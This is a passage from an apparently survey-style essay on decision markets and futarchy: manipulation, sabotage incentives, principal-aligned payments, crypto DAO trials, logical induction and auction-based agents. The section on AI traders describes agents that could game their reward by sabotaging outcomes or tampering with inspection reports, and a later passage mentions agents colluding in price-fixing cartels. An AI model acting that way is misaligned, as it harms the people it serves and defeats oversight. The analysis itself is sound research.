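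A related mechanism is meant for training AI models. Copies of one model take turns adding information until the next copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. A human evaluator then uses all this information to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision, and rewards each copy accordingly. A copy that mentions the flaw but not the repair can expect another copy to earn a reward by mentioning the repair. The evaluator can assign rewards without waiting for the outcome, but their accuracy depends on the evaluator's final judgment.

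This mechanism can also suppress the truth. Suppose a warning about a model is correct, but a misleading rebuttal is easy to produce and only a very expensive experiment could refute it. A copy that expects the rebuttal will leave out the warning. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract version of this case and hope to prove a limit on how much harm it can do. They have built a working server for the market version, but they report no experiments on whether it improves decisions.

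### Outcomes that come too late

Even people who know what an action will do may have little reason to bet on it if the effects are decades away. *Issues with Futarchy* notes that a trader who thinks a contract is mispriced by 10% will happily invest if it settles in a year, but over 20 years the same gain comes to less than half a percent a year. A policy that raised welfare for 20 years and then lowered it for the next 100 might therefore pass.

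The trader doesn't have to hold the contract to the end, and can sell at a profit next year if other traders have come to share the same opinion. This makes long-term markets more useful than the 20-year wait suggests, but a trader who plans to sell early is betting on what other traders will think next year. Those traders will also be looking for later buyers, so a shared mistake could last a long time.

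There is also little evidence that anyone forecasts well over such periods. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but it tested only people. An ideal test for AI would be to remove a model's knowledge of modern events and then have it predict them.

### Why markets undervalue catastrophe

No amount of patience helps if the outcome destroys the traders or their money. Let p be the chance of a disaster, and let v be the value of a dollar after it, as a fraction of what a dollar is worth otherwise. A contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens costs x. The buyer breaks even when

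p × v × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × x

so the odds implied by the price, x/(1 − x), are the true odds multiplied by v. If the chance of disaster is 20% and money would lose half its value, the contract trades at about 11 cents. Demski pointed out that this error can be corrected by using other conditional bets to forecast the value of money. But if v is zero, the price is zero whatever the risk, and there is nothing to correct.

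A decision market can then choose a disastrous action even if every trader knows the danger. Suppose a government is deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system, with welfare measured from 0 to 1. Deployment has a 90% chance of giving 0.90 and a 10% chance of killing everyone, which counts as 0, so its expected welfare is 0.81. Waiting gives 0.85 for certain. But deployment contracts trade at 0.90, because traders care only about the cases in which they survive to collect, so under the max rule the government deploys the system. Random testing wouldn't help, since traders still couldn't collect after a disaster.

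In theory, ordinary prices could reveal the risk of extinction. If everyone expected a 10% chance of extinction on a particular date, contracts for fresh food delivered after that date should cost about 10% less than contracts for delivery before it. But a trader who sees that the market has overlooked the danger can't make much money by correcting the error. The trader can only spend savings sooner, which does little to move prices.

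Demski proposes settling the bets before the disaster, through a slower procedure that people trust. A market on fundamental physics might settle when a respected journal publishes a result, because nobody can directly check what a particle did. Similarly, a panel could spend a year estimating how many people the proposed AI system would kill, and the market would pay traders according to that estimate, while they were still alive. The market would forecast the panel's estimate in time for the government's decision.

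This gives traders a reason to report the danger, but only as far as they expect the panel to recognise it, since they would lose money betting on a risk the panel overlooked. The proposal works best when an investigation can uncover facts that some traders already know or can predict, such as the engineers' failed safety test. It does little when nobody can find the answer. The government must also finish the investigation even if it has decided not to deploy the system, because otherwise bets against deployment would go unpaid. Panels are expensive, so a government with many such decisions could investigate a few at random and pay more on bets about those.

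Demski also suggested settling claims with models. Anyone who claimed that an action would be catastrophic would have to supply a fairly short computer program that fitted the data so far and predicted the disaster. An opponent would have to supply an equally plausible program that predicted no disaster. The programs would determine the payments. This might also discourage the futarchy exploit, because people who made false claims about an action could lose money even if nobody tried it. Demski had not worked out the details. Two programs can fit the same data and disagree about a hazard that has never occurred, so somebody would still have to judge which was more plausible.

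### Choosing what to measure

Better forecasting doesn't help if the mechanism measures the wrong outcome. Suppose the AI company would have 100 incidents a year with one monitoring system, which would detect 20 of them, and 50 with the other, which would detect 45. If the company picks the system with fewer detected incidents, perfect forecasts will lead it to the first system, even though twice as many incidents would occur. Less accurate forecasts might have led it to the second system by mistake.

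*Issues with Futarchy* describes a trade-off between measures that are hard to manipulate and measures that capture what people care about. Gross domestic product and life expectancy are relatively hard to falsify, but a policy can raise them without making life better. The post's deliberately exaggerated example is a law requiring people to spend an hour a day handing one another $100 bills, with every payment counted as output. Asking people how well they feel is closer to what matters, but companies could bribe the pollsters, influence who responds, or run campaigns that change what people mean by a seven out of ten.

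Combining many measures covers more of what people value but also creates more targets for manipulation. Courts could punish those who manipulate the figures, although *Issues with Futarchy* expects this to be very hard. Hanson assumes that people can tell a rich and happy nation from a poor and miserable one, but that is a large difference. A market must often compare policies whose effects differ so little that a flaw in the measure could reverse their ranking.

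A principal can ask for separate forecasts and weigh them itself instead of combining everything into one number. The AI company could ask how many incidents each monitoring system would detect, how many more a later audit would find and what each system would cost. *Issues with Futarchy* is more hopeful about using decision markets this way, to inform voters without binding them. But when people make the final choice, it can depend on information the traders lack, so decision selection bias can return.

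## Can traders buy the decision or bring about the outcome they bet on?

Traders can interfere with a decision market even if it measures exactly what the principal cares about. Ben sold Ana 100 replacement contracts at 60 cents each, so he gains $60 if the water company replaces its main and the new one leaks. He would therefore profit from damaging the new main. A contractor who wants the job of laying it could bid up replacement contracts to try to get the company to choose replacement.

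### Causing an event to win a bet

Suppose contracts that pay $1 if an accident happens trade at 10 cents. Someone who can cause the accident could make $9,000 by spending $1,000 on these contracts. Someone who can prevent it would make only about $111 by spending the same amount on the opposite contracts, which trade at 90 cents. Demski pointed out that prediction markets therefore pay best for making unlikely things happen, and that it is easier to surprise people by destroying something than by creating it.

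Decision markets often create this situation, because the max rule favours actions that will probably succeed. If replacement contracts trade at 75 cents, a trader who can make the new main leak earns 300%, while one who can prevent a leak earns 33%.

Demski proposed changing the deposits. When the price p is below one half, the buyer adds a reserve of 1 − 2p and gets it back at settlement, whatever the outcome. Someone betting on the more likely outcome borrows the same amount. At a price of 10 cents, the reserve and the loan are both 80 cents.

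| Contract at 10 cents | Deposit | Amount collected | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market, trader causes the accident | $0.10 | $1.00 | 900% |
| Ordinary market, trader prevents it | $0.90 | $1.00 | 11% |
| Demski's scheme, trader causes the accident | $0.90 | $1.80 | 100% |
| Demski's scheme, trader prevents it | $0.10 | $0.20 | 100% |

The profit is 100% at any price, because each side's deposit equals what it stands to win.

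Outside lenders can undo this. The saboteur is sure to get the 80-cent reserve back, so a lender can safely supply it for a small fee. The saboteur then risks only 10 cents and makes almost 900% again. Demski's answer was to fund the guard's loan from the saboteur's reserve, so that the reserve is lost if the accident happens and the guard can't repay. This should make lenders more cautious, but a lender with first claim on everything the saboteur collects would still be safe. The saboteur receives the full $1 from the two deposits if the accident happens and 80 cents if it doesn't, and either amount covers the loan.

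The scheme also equalises only percentage returns. The saboteur still gains 90 cents per contract and the guard 10 cents, so it does little to restrain someone with plenty of money. The reserve also reduces honest forecasters' returns. A trader who thinks the accident has a 20% chance would expect a 100% return in the ordinary market, but only 11% after adding the reserve. Demski accepted this drawback.

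Zero-sum scoring doesn't remove the incentive for sabotage either. A forecaster that plans to damage the main knows something its rivals don't, and can beat them by forecasting a leak. *How Markets Price Reality* (Goodell and Ugalde) points out that prediction markets also give people a financial stake in how outcomes are described and verified. A forecaster might find it cheaper to bribe the inspector to report a leak than to cause one.

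### Payments that never reward harm

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to harm the principal. They were concerned that markets on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism and that company markets on product releases might encourage sabotage.

For a yes-or-no question, this means that once a forecast is in, the payment for the worse outcome must never exceed the payment for the better one. The quadratic score breaks this rule. A forecaster who gives the new main a 10% chance of lasting earns 19 cents if it lasts and 99 cents if it leaks. A $1 bonus for success fixes the problem. Let x be 1 if the main lasts and 0 if it leaks, and let r be the forecast. The payment is then

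1 + x − (x − r)² = 1 + 2rx − r²

The forecaster who reported 10% now earns $1.19 if the main lasts and 99 cents if it leaks. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so it doesn't affect the incentive for honesty. Apart from a flat dollar paid either way, this payment is exactly twice what an expert receives when Oesterheld and Conitzer sell the expert shares in the principal's utility. It therefore discourages steering as well as sabotage.

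*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea to a worker whose own speed affects the outcome. Suppose a task takes at most 10 days, the prediction is 6 days, and the worker's score is minus the squared error. A worker who could finish on day 4 would do better by idling until day 6. Subtracting another 20x − x² points for finishing on day x removes this incentive, because finishing on day 4 then scores −68 and finishing on day 6 scores −84. The best prediction is still the average finishing time. If the manager's score follows the same formula, the worker and manager also gain nothing by agreeing on a late date and working slowly to match it.

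Principal-aligned payments become expensive when there are many forecasters. Under a quadratic market scoring rule, a trader who lowers the forecast from 80% to 30% earns 55 cents if the main leaks and loses 45 cents if it lasts. A $1 bonus paid if the main lasts would cancel the difference. But a bonus that depended on the trader's own report would distort that report, so the bonus must be $1.60, enough to cover a trader who lowers the forecast to zero. If 100 traders each arrive when the forecast is 80%, their bonuses come to $160. Without bonuses, a market that opened at 80% would cost the company at most 64 cents. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned.

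Paying every forecaster this way also rules out ordinary trading, in which someone always gains from failure. The principal controls only its own payments, so a saboteur could still bet on another exchange that there will be a leak, or sell the company's shares.

### When other traders correct a pushed price

A trader who pushes a price away from its correct value gives other traders a chance to profit by betting against the change. Whether they take it depends on how much money they have and how likely they are to be paid.

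Suppose replacement contracts are worth 60 cents and relining contracts trade at their correct value of 65. A contractor who will make $500,000 if the company replaces the main bids replacement up to 66 cents and buys every contract offered at that price. The contractor loses an average of 6 cents on each, so the $500,000 covers the expected loss until other traders have sold about 8.3 million contracts. To sell that many, they would have to deposit about $2.8 million for two years, for an expected return of about 8% a year. They would lose the whole deposit if the main lasts.

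These traders also collect only if the company replaces the main, as the contractor wants. If they push the price below 65 cents, the company relines the main and the operator cancels their trades. A profit-seeking trader would rather keep selling at 66 cents than stop the replacement, so the selling mostly adds to the contractor's expenses without blocking the job. The contractor gives up only when supporting the price costs more than the job is worth to it or it runs out of money.

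Manipulators can even make a market more accurate. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009) that informed traders profit from people who trade for reasons other than accuracy, which gives informed traders more reason to do research. This works best if informed traders have enough money to respond and know that somebody may be manipulating the price.

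A principal could instead let bidders buy the decision openly, at a price that reflects its quality. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2018) describes an auction in which each bidder reports how much it values being chosen and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a main that lasts is worth $500,000 to the water company. One contractor values the job at $60,000 and has an 80% chance of success, so its bid totals $460,000 ($60,000 plus 80% of $500,000). Another values the job at $100,000 and has a 65% chance, so its bid totals $425,000. The first contractor wins, pays the second's total, and collects $500,000 if the main lasts, for an average gain of $35,000. The second could win by exaggerating, but it would then pay $460,000 for something worth $425,000 to it.

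Unlike Boutilier's deductions, the auction does not require knowing each contractor's stake in advance, and it gives the winner a strong reason to lay a good main. However, it counts a contractor's private gain as equal in value to the company's, and few contractors could afford the payment. It also does nothing about people outside the auction who would profit from a leak.

### Experiments on manipulation

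Early field experiments suggested that prices soon recover after someone tries to manipulate them. In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer reported placing random bets on racehorses and cancelling them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect on prices beyond a short transition.

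Laboratory results are mixed. In *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a reason to push prices up, but the other traders allowed for this and prices stayed just as accurate. In *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (2013), Deck, Lin and Porter found that manipulators with enough money could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2022), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that merely suspecting manipulation led people to ignore useful prices and make worse decisions.

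Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on the site Manifold. In each of 817 markets, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. The initial gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered groups shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Among markets that had not settled by then, the gap was 5.9 points, so traders had corrected only about 41% of it in two months.

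Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the half with the most traders, 33% of the push had disappeared after a week, compared with 17% in the other half. The figure was 47% for questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. A forecast from another source may help because traders can check the price against it, instead of assuming that a price change reflects new information.

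Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market to explain why the correction was incomplete. Eleven traders with widely different beliefs undid only about 40% of a 5-point push, even when the price did not change their beliefs. Each trader was risk-averse and had limited money, so their trades moved the price only part of the way back. When the traders instead treated the price as entirely accurate, they did not correct the push at all.

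The real markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and each push cost at most $2 in play money, so traders had little to gain by correcting it. But a follow-up on 110 real-money markets gave similar results. Pushes of 4 points, which cost an average of $15.72, faded but remained visible on every day of the test. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because a determined manipulator could trade repeatedly. They also expect a push of the same size to last longer in a large market, where undoing it costs more, but they haven't tested this.

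None of these markets was used to choose an action. In a decision market, a manipulator has to keep the price wrong only until the principal decides, so a distortion that takes weeks to fade could be enough to change the decision. But more traders might step in to correct the price if they knew a decision depended on it.

### Futarchy in crypto organisations

The longest-running real use of futarchy is in crypto organisations, which hold a treasury, issue a tradable token and make decisions partly through software. At MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, each proposal opens two markets in the organisation's token, one whose trades count only if the proposal passes and one whose trades count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the first market. Since November 2023, at least 96 proposals in 14 organisations have gone through such markets. Blockworks'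 *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model* describes adoption as limited and names Sanctum as the first other Solana project to adopt the system fully.

Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* recounts one attempt to buy a decision. A trader, Ben Hawkins, proposed buying $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal through. Other traders bet against him, and the proposal failed. This account comes from MetaDAO's founder, and an attempt that succeeded might never have come to light. Hawkins also stood to gain at most $50,000, the full value of the tokens, and a larger prize would have justified a longer attempt.

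MetaDAO has since tried to make its markets harder to manipulate. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, new organisations that launch on MetaDAO now automatically put some of their trading funds into their decision markets, and six launched that quarter. It is hard to tell whether any of these markets lead to good decisions, because rejected proposals never go ahead and no second body makes the same decisions for comparison.

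Token prices also respond to much besides the proposal. In *Futarchy, Today*, Hajjar (2024) argues for forecasting a specific measure instead, partly for this reason and partly because traders may guess what other traders like. Hajjar's company, Butter, ran a trial of this kind in 2025 for Optimism, a blockchain network that funds projects built on it. A play-money market and Optimism's Grants Council each picked 5 projects from the same 22. Each grant was worth 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Forecasters estimated how much the value of assets deposited with each project would grow over 84 days if it received a grant.

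Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades. The market's picks gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. The two sides shared two picks. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer that either side chose.

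The forecasts were much too high. The market's five picks were forecast to gain about $239 million in total but gained about $31 million. Its favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million but gained nothing, apparently because of confusion about which deposits counted. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged exaggeration and that some people traded to influence the grants. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) also had to correct the settlement results, because the software had read a 790% profit as 7.9 instead of 790.

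One council member disputed the council's use as a baseline, saying it had received little more than a list of names, had left some of its votes blank, and would have preferred a comparison with random picks. Optimism replied that it had told the council to follow its usual process. *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* adds that Balancer & Beets' deposits fell when measured in the cryptocurrency ether, so its gain in dollars came from rising prices.

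A more serious weakness was that forecasters estimated how much a project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. This gave projects that would have grown anyway an advantage over those that needed the money. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects on either side of the cutoff, where the fifth- and sixth-ranked projects had almost identical forecasts. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for earlier growth. The trial therefore shows that a market can pick much the same projects as a committee, but not that its picks were a better use of the money.

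The Uniswap Foundation and Optimism jointly funded Butter's work, and the foundation planned its own grant market. Optimism expected that market, which would not use play money, to show whether real stakes improve the forecasts.

### Does futarchy need a gatekeeper?

Someone who submits a proposal to a futarchy can also trade on it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the proposer can write the terms so that the token prices stop measuring what the proposal would do for the organisation. For example, vague terms may deter sceptical traders, who can't tell a bad proposal from a good one with undisclosed details. A proposer might also threaten to harm the organisation if it rejects the proposal. The prices could then be correct and still favour giving in, even though a firm policy of refusing would have discouraged the threat.

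The post concludes that reviewers must screen proposals before trading begins. It acknowledges that they could let their own harmful proposals through and block everyone else's, so the organisation would again depend on trusting a few people. Some people at MetaDAO already have this kind of power. According to Blockworks, three of six keyholders can together remove or cancel proposals.

One commenter thought traders would protect the organisation without reviewers. If it let someone take 2% of its value, traders would expect others to try the same and would mark the token down by much more than 2%. Someone replied that every proposal faces the same test, so approving one doesn't make the next easier to approve. Approval might only reveal that the organisation was already vulnerable, which would be another case of decision selection bias. Either way, the lower price would block the harmful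 proposal. But the same suspicion could block a good proposal that looked like a favour.

### What changes when AI agents trade

Automated traders already did much of the trading on Manifold when Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment, yet the experiment's effects on prices lasted for months. More capable AI traders would probably correct small markets better, since studying one more question takes them little effort. But a fast manipulator could also move the price seconds before the principal decides. Averaging prices over a longer period makes this harder, but it gives news more time to arrive between the first trades and the decision, which brings back selection bias.

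An AI trader can also make many copies of itself. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots from its trial, about 90% of sign-ups. It gave each newcomer free play money, so anyone who could open more accounts could gain more influence. Real money removes this advantage, because a thousand copies with a dollar each are no richer than one trader with $1,000. But a thousand accounts can still make one opinion look like a consensus, and in Rasooly and Rozzi's model a false price lasts longer when traders learn from it. Honest copies of one model also give less protection than the same number of independent traders would, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

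Sabotage is a greater danger when the agents that trade can also influence the outcomes they bet on. Suppose an AI agent runs the water company's pumps and trades in its markets. If developers train the agent on its trading profits, they will reinforce whatever made its bets profitable, including pump settings that burst the main. The agent might also alter the inspector's report. In tests, AI models have sometimes tampered with the scoring instead of completing the task. The water company can keep its own forecasting models away from the pumps and the inspection records, but it can't do this with anonymous traders whose abilities it doesn't know.

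Principal-aligned payments may be more practical for AI models than for people, because the extra cost that Shi and colleagues identified is a serious obstacle when the payments are in dollars but not when they are points in training. However, a bonus for good outcomes gives the model a stake in what happens, and Bengio and colleagues want a predictor to have no such stake. A model that scores higher when the main lasts has no reason to damage it, but would still gain by hiding a leak from the inspector.

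## Can one AI make its choices through an internal market?

The traders in a market can be small programs inside one AI system, each with its own way of forecasting or choosing. Each program's money can be a running record of how well it has done. The system then believes what the prices imply, or does what a successful program recommends. These traders have no outside stake in the decision, but a bet on an action that the system doesn't take is still void. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to build an agent around a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner whose beliefs are market prices.

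### Beliefs as prices

Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, such as the result of a coin toss, but not uncertainty about the result of a calculation. It requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, basic arithmetic implies it, so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit, even without calculating it.

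*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market in which a share in each mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A price of 10 cents represents a 10% probability that the statement is true. A slow process proves one theorem after another, and programs trade the shares before the proofs arrive. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

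This condition has many consequences. Suppose the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for later and later digits. A program that sold one share at a time would gain an average of 5 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit, so the price must approach 10 cents unless some efficient program can predict the digits. The limit on risk rules out programs that buy 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, because their possible losses would grow without limit even if they profited on every batch.

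Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using these prices when two programs are about to play a game and neither can yet prove what the other will do. In the meantime, the statement "the other program will cooperate" would have a price. An agent's own next action is also the output of a computation, so the agent can price statements about that too.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that produces such prices, but they call it impractical. It wastes computing power, its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear, and it does not make decisions.

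### The five-and-ten problem

The obvious way to make choices with an internal market is to price the utility of each action, conditional on taking it, and take the action with the highest price (the max rule). Garrabrant's agent uses this rule to choose between $5, worth 0.5 in utility, and $10, worth 1. A rich trader can keep it taking $5 through the futarchy exploit, by falsely betting that $10 would yield less utility. Because the agent then never takes $10, those bets are void and the trader loses nothing on them.

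The prices in this example still meet the definition of a logical inductor, because anyone who bets that $10 is worth more gets a refund, so no trader can exploit the mistake. A market can therefore meet this standard of rationality forever while its agent earns half of what it could.

Not every logical inductor behaves this way. Eisenstat pointed out that if prices were consistent with everything proved so far, the agent would choose correctly here, because it could prove what $10 is worth. But the example represents harder choices, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to learn from experience.

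Random testing would provide that experience. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action that the market gives less than a small probability ε of being taken. It then learns to take $10 in all but a fraction ε of decisions. Besides the risk of testing a disastrous action, Garrabrant saw a larger problem, which is that an action may have different effects when the agent takes it as a test. Let A be 5 or 10, let P be the market's probability that the agent will take 5, and let the utility be

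(A + 100P)/1000

An agent that reliably took 5 would get a utility of 0.105, and one that reliably took 10 would get 0.010. But the market can't predict a test, so P is the same whichever action the agent tests. Taking 10 therefore yields 0.005 more than taking 5 in tests, so the agent learns to take 10 and gets about 90% less utility than if it reliably took 5.

Another idea is to give each trader a twin with the same knowledge and use zero-sum scoring between the two, which would remove the profit from steering the agent's choice. A commenter noted that prices for untaken actions would still date from when the market was less sure what the agent would do. The commenter expected these old prices to be fairly reasonable, but nothing guarantees it.

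### Investing in policies

In reply to Demski's ideas for repairing futarchy, another commenter suggested that investors put money behind policies instead of forecasts. The agent picks each policy with a probability proportional to the money behind it. If the result falls short of the best possible one, the backers of the chosen policy lose money to the backers of the others. The rich trader in the five-and-ten problem could no longer use void bets to keep the agent from taking $10. It would have to back $5 and would lose money whenever the agent took $5.

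The commenter presented this as the market version of EXP3, an algorithm for bandit problems. In these problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a gambler repeatedly chooses one machine from a row and sees only what that machine pays. Many algorithms assume that each machine has fixed odds. *Adversarial Bandits and the Exp3 Algorithm* (2013) explains the case where payoffs can follow any pattern, so every choice the gambler makes may turn out to be the worst one. No gambler can guarantee large winnings under those conditions, so success is measured by regret, which is how much less the gambler wins in total than they would have won by playing the best single machine every time.

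EXP3 gives each option a weight and usually picks options in proportion to their weights. In the version that counts losses, suppose it picks an option that had probability p, and the reward falls short of the maximum by L. It then multiplies that option's weight by

e^(−ηL/p)

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Dividing by p does the same work as in the weighted payments of Chen and colleagues, so the average charge is ηL however popular the option is.

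Suppose taking $5 starts with nine times the weight of taking $10, and η is 0.1. Taking $5 falls short by 0.5, so its weight shrinks by about 5% per decision on average, and its lead disappears after about 44 decisions. With a suitable η, total regret grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so regret per decision falls towards zero.

A drawback of this guarantee is that, as the commenter noted, investing would be quite risky even for someone who knew exactly what was going to happen, because chance decides whose policy the agent tries. A decision market gives steadier estimates but lacks the guarantee, so the commenter would run both kinds together. The lottery can also choose bad policies, since a policy with a millionth of the money gets a millionth of the decisions, however dangerous it is.

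### Bidding for the right to decide

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace the lottery with an auction. The bidders are programs that they call hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends one of the available actions and promises a reward between 0 and 1. Its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent actually gets. Its new wealth is

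old wealth + allowance + reward − bid

Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, whether or not its bid wins, so that one with no money can eventually bid again. The winning bid is also the agent's estimate of the reward.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose one hypothesis has a wealth of 1,000, recommends $5 and promises 0.5. Another has a wealth of 0.6, recommends $10 and promises 1. The poorer one bids 0.6, wins, receives 1, and can bid 1 from then on. To compete, the richer one would have to bid 1 for an action worth 0.5. It would lose 0.5 every time it won and run out of wealth after about 2,000 wins. It cannot bet that $10 is worthless, because a hypothesis can bid only on the action it recommends.

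Selling the right to choose to the highest bidder normally favours overconfidence. In this auction, an overconfident bidder wins at first but loses money each time it breaks a promise, and soon it can't afford to bid as much as it promises. The auction also never needs to choose at random. Chen and colleagues proved that a market following the max rule can't strictly reward honest forecasts of every action. The auction gives up the full set of forecasts and collects only a recommendation that its backer will pay for.

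### What counts as rational

The auction is one way to meet a more general standard for being a boundedly rational inductive agent. The standard has two parts.

Under the no-overestimation criterion, the average of the agent's estimate minus its reward over the first T rounds must have a limit of at most zero as T grows.

Under the coverage criterion, an agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more reward than the agent's own estimate only if the hypothesis keeps falling short when tested. If a hypothesis exceeds the agent's estimate only finitely often, the criterion requires nothing of the agent. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must follow its recommendation in infinitely many test rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promised reward over those tests, must also fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

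Each criterion is weak without the other. An agent that always took $5 and estimated 0.5 would never overestimate, and one that always estimated 1 would satisfy coverage because no hypothesis could promise more. Together the criteria force the agent to find good actions, since its estimates must be at least as high as every reliable promise and its rewards must live up to those estimates.

The auction satisfies no-overestimation because no hypothesis's wealth can go negative. Winners therefore can't overpay in total by more than the allowances they have received, and the rules require the average allowance per round to shrink to zero. The auction satisfies coverage because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so a hypothesis that still can't afford its promise must have lost that money in tests.

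### Betting on the digits of π

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the two criteria with a repeated choice. In round t, the agent can take a known payment x, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π (0 or 1). Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit, but this soon becomes impossible in practice. If the digits look random to any program the agent can run, it should take the bet when x is below one half and the payment when x is above it.

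One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. Its promises are always accurate, so its record can't fall, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least x from some round on.

Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test, provided the agent can't pick out digits that are more likely to be 0 for its tests. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below one half. (A promise of exactly one half would be less useful, because its record would wander up and down instead of rising.)

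The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and one half, and no-overestimation requires it to earn that much on average. Suppose x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Always taking the payment earns 0.5 on average, and so does always taking the bet. To earn the required 0.6, the agent must take the bet at 0.3 and the payment at 0.7 in almost every round.

### What the theory proves

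Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some action always gives at least a certain reward when the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify both the action and this minimum reward, then the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high. Similar results cover actions whose rewards are random or only look random to the agent.

These results use only rewards that the agent received. Regret also depends on the rewards other actions would have given, which can lead to strange advice when rewards depend on the agent's own disposition. Suppose the first of two actions gives a reward of ¼ + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second always gives p/4 more. An agent certain to take the first action receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since the second would have given 1. An agent certain to take the second receives 0.25 and has no regret. Minimising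 regret would therefore cut the agent's reward by two thirds. Because the theory uses only received rewards, it agrees with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees every choice, including tests, a hypothesis that recommends taking one box correctly predicts a reward of a million dollars, and the agent learns to follow it.

Two agents of this kind can also learn to cooperate in a game where each would gain by betraying the other. They can settle close to any outcome that gives both of them more than they could secure alone. These outcomes include honest cooperation, but they can also include price-fixing cartels. The theorem doesn't predict which of the many possible outcomes the agents will reach.

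The auction must have more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, though only slightly more. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, always recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that prediction.

### How long is the long run?

All the guarantees about average rewards hold in the limit, so a million bad decisions at the start would not violate them. Learning could be slow because a hypothesis may have to save its allowance for many rounds before it can win. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example formula, the hypothesis in position i on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the agent keeps taking $5 on a bid of 0.5, and the hypothesis that recommends $10 is tenth on the list. It can't win until it has saved more than 0.5, which would take about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Replacing n with its square root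 still satisfies the theorem's conditions and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but gives every bad hypothesis more money to spend on tests.

The theory also covers only the reward from the current decision. If the agent could earn a reward of 0.6 by selling a water pump or 0.5 by running it for another day, it would learn to sell the pump, even though it might then have nothing to run on later days.

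*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers bidders that plan several steps ahead. The post, which grew out of joint work with Eisenstat, says the auction solves the problem of untaken actions. However, if each step has its own auction, an outsider can ruin a plan by outbidding its owner halfway through. Bidders could instead buy a whole sequence of actions, but then it is unclear whether they should have to sell when someone offers more. If they don't have to, a bidder that starts out rich can buy long sequences of future actions cheaply and use the steady income to keep rivals out.

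Forced sales create the "Hyena problem" of the title. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss and then pays 15 for heads or 5 for tails, so it is worth 10 on average. After the toss, a second bidder offers 11 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The original buyer must sell for 11 after heads and collects 5 after tails, an average of 8, so it will pay no more than 8 for the action. If another action is worth 9, the agent chooses that one even though it is worth less. The original buyer could protect itself with bids that depend on the coin, but it would have to keep track of many details that don't affect the plan's average value. A separate prediction market could supply those details, but this could bring back the five-and-ten problem.

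Early tests can also do permanent damage. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always promises a reward of 0.9 for an action that yields 0, and the next-best bid is 0.5. Under the example formula, its allowance would cover at least 15 tests in the first million rounds. Tests become rarer after that but never stop. This is acceptable when a failed test loses one round's reward. But rewards can't go below zero, so the theory gives a catastrophe the same score as a wasted turn. It also assumes that the agent always gets another decision.

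## Can a predictor safely decide which actions another AI may take?

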